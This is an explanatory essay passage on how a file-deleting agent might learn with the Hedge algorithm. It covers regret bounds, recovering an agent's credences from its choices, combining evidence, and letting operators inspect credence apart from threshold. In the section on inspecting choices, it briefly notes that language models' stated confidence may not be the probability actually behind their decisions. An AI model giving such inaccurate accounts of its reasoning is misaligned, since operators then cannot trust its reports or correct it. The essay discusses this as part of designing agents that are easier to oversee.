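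Suppose an agent can either delete a file or hold it. Rescale the utilities so that deleting a file with a backup has a loss of 0, holding a file has a loss of 0.01, and deleting a file without a backup has a loss of 1. For 10,000 rounds, the recommended learning rate is about 0.024. The agent starts with a 0.5 chance of deleting. If the first file has no backup, the agent's chance of deleting the next one falls to about 0.494. If the first file has a backup, that chance rises to about 0.50006.

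The guarantee follows from the total weight W. It can never be smaller than the weight of the best option, so after T rounds ln W is at least −ηL*, where L* is that option's total loss. It started at ln N, and each round it falls by at least η times the algorithm's expected loss, minus at most η²/8. Combining these facts gives

regret ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8

where regret is the algorithm's expected total loss minus L*. With η = √(8 ln N/T), the bound is √(T ln N/2), as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) reports. A simpler analysis in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound twice as large. Dividing by T and returning to the original utilities, the average regret per round is at most

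(range of outcomes) × √(ln N/(2T))

The range for the files is 100, from −99 to 1.

| Rounds | Bound with 2 options | Bound with 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 5.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 1.86 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The bound grows slowly with the number of options, so the options can include many different rules for reading logs. It holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary who can't foresee the random draws. But after 10,000 rounds the bound is still 0.59 per file, and an agent can gain at most 1 from a file. If 99.5% of files have a backup, always deleting earns 0.5 per file, so Hedge could average −0.09 within the bound, which is worse than never deleting anything.

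Hedge can do better than the bound. If 97% of files have a backup, it should average a loss of roughly 0.29 per file over 10,000 rounds. But while learning to hold, it will delete about 1,450 files, including more than 40 that had no copy. An agent that began with a credence of 0.97 would have destroyed none.

Worst-case bounds for Hedge can be too pessimistic. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on the worst-case rate, but easier sequences allow better guarantees. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) gives a version whose total regret is at most 4√(V ln N) + 2 ln N + 1/2, where V depends on the sequence and is at most T. If V were only 100 after 10,000 rounds, the average bound for the files would fall from 0.59 to about 0.35, which is still large compared with an expected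 gain of 0.5.

Getting the feedback is a bigger obstacle. The update in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses the loss of every option, including those the agent didn't take, so somebody has to check for a backup even when the agent holds off. If that check takes little effort, the agent could usually have asked for it before deciding.

It's also debatable whether Hedge uses no credences. *Online Learning* (2018) treats the starting weights as a prior over the options, and *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes the update as a step from prior to posterior. The update is exactly Bayes' rule when the options are forecasters, η is 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to what happened. In the file example, however, the weights are on the actions, deleting and holding, and they depend on the payoffs,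 so a 0.494 chance of deleting doesn't mean the agent is 49.4% confident that a backup exists.

### Adjusting to new stakes

The running tally shows what an agent can lose by merging probabilities with utilities. The tally is −98 both for a new disk with no record and for a disk with 99 successes and one failure. The chance of a good backup is 0.5 for the new disk and 100/102, or about 0.98, for the other. At the original stakes, the agent should hold off deleting either way. If the threshold falls to 0.9, it should still hold off for the new disk but delete for the other. An agent that has kept only the tally can't tell the two disks apart, but one that has stored the probability can compare it with the new threshold.

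The strongest reply is that the trainer could vary the stakes and show them to the agent. A well-trained agent would then delete in the right cases at every threshold. But an observer could find its credence by raising the threshold until it stopped deleting, so its policy would still contain that probability.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result of this kind for agents that can pursue many goals. The observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and sees which one it pursues. For example, it might have to run a backup job 400 times and achieve either at most k successes or more than k. The value of k at which it switches goals reveals roughly how often it expects the job to succeed. If the agent achieves goals with up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in a recovered probability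 P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.995 and δ = 0.1, n must be above about 440 for this bound to guarantee an error below 0.005, which is small enough to tell 0.995 from 0.99. The error falls faster for agents that are close to optimal. But Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn about rare events, and a missing backup is a rare event. They also prove that one can't recover anything about these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at goals it must achieve in one step.

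So an agent that can handle enough different goals still uses probabilities, though it may never state them. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, but an agent that has to guess whether a backup exists can't. Training also doesn't always produce this flexibility, since higher penalties for wrong answers hardly changed how often language models abstained.

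### Combining evidence

Suppose 90% of files have a backup. One program reads the logs and another reads the disk's own records. For a particular file, each program's evidence alone would raise the probability of a backup to 0.97, so each recommends holding. If the two kinds of evidence are independent given whether the backup exists, we can multiply the starting odds of 9 to 1 by about 3.6 for each source, which gives odds of about 116 to 1, or a probability of 0.991. The agent should therefore delete the file, but it couldn't work this out from the two recommendations to hold alone.

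*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* gives an everyday example. Someone looking for a cat in a garden hears a meow and remembers where the cat usually hides, and should weight each clue by its reliability. A recommendation to look in the bushes, on its own, doesn't include the information needed to weight it.

A single policy trained on both sources would learn to combine them. It could also learn how the sources depend on each other, which two separate probabilities don't show. For example, if both programs read the same faulty clock, multiplying the odds would count its error twice. But the training needs examples in which both sources appear together. If a colleague sends a kind of note the agent has never seen, a separate probability lets the agent use it immediately, provided the agent can judge how reliable and how independent the note is.

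### Inspecting the reason for a choice

An operator who sees only that an agent holds off can't tell whether it doubts the backup or considers the loss very serious. If its credence is 0.60, it needs better evidence, but if its credence is 0.995 and its threshold is 0.999, somebody should review how it weighed the possible losses. Keeping the credence and threshold separate lets the operator correct one without changing the other.

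However, a displayed probability may not be the one behind the agent's choice, as with many language models' stated confidence. An operator might learn more by testing the policy on varied cases, and the method of Richens and colleagues recovers probabilities this way without access to the agent's activations. But they stress that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, so a recovered probability may not be the reason for a particular deletion.

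A designer can avoid this difficulty by having one program estimate the probability and another apply the threshold, so that the operator sees the same number used to make the decision. The estimate still has to distinguish good cases from bad ones, or it will be no more useful than an average, as happened with the external rule for consulting an expert.
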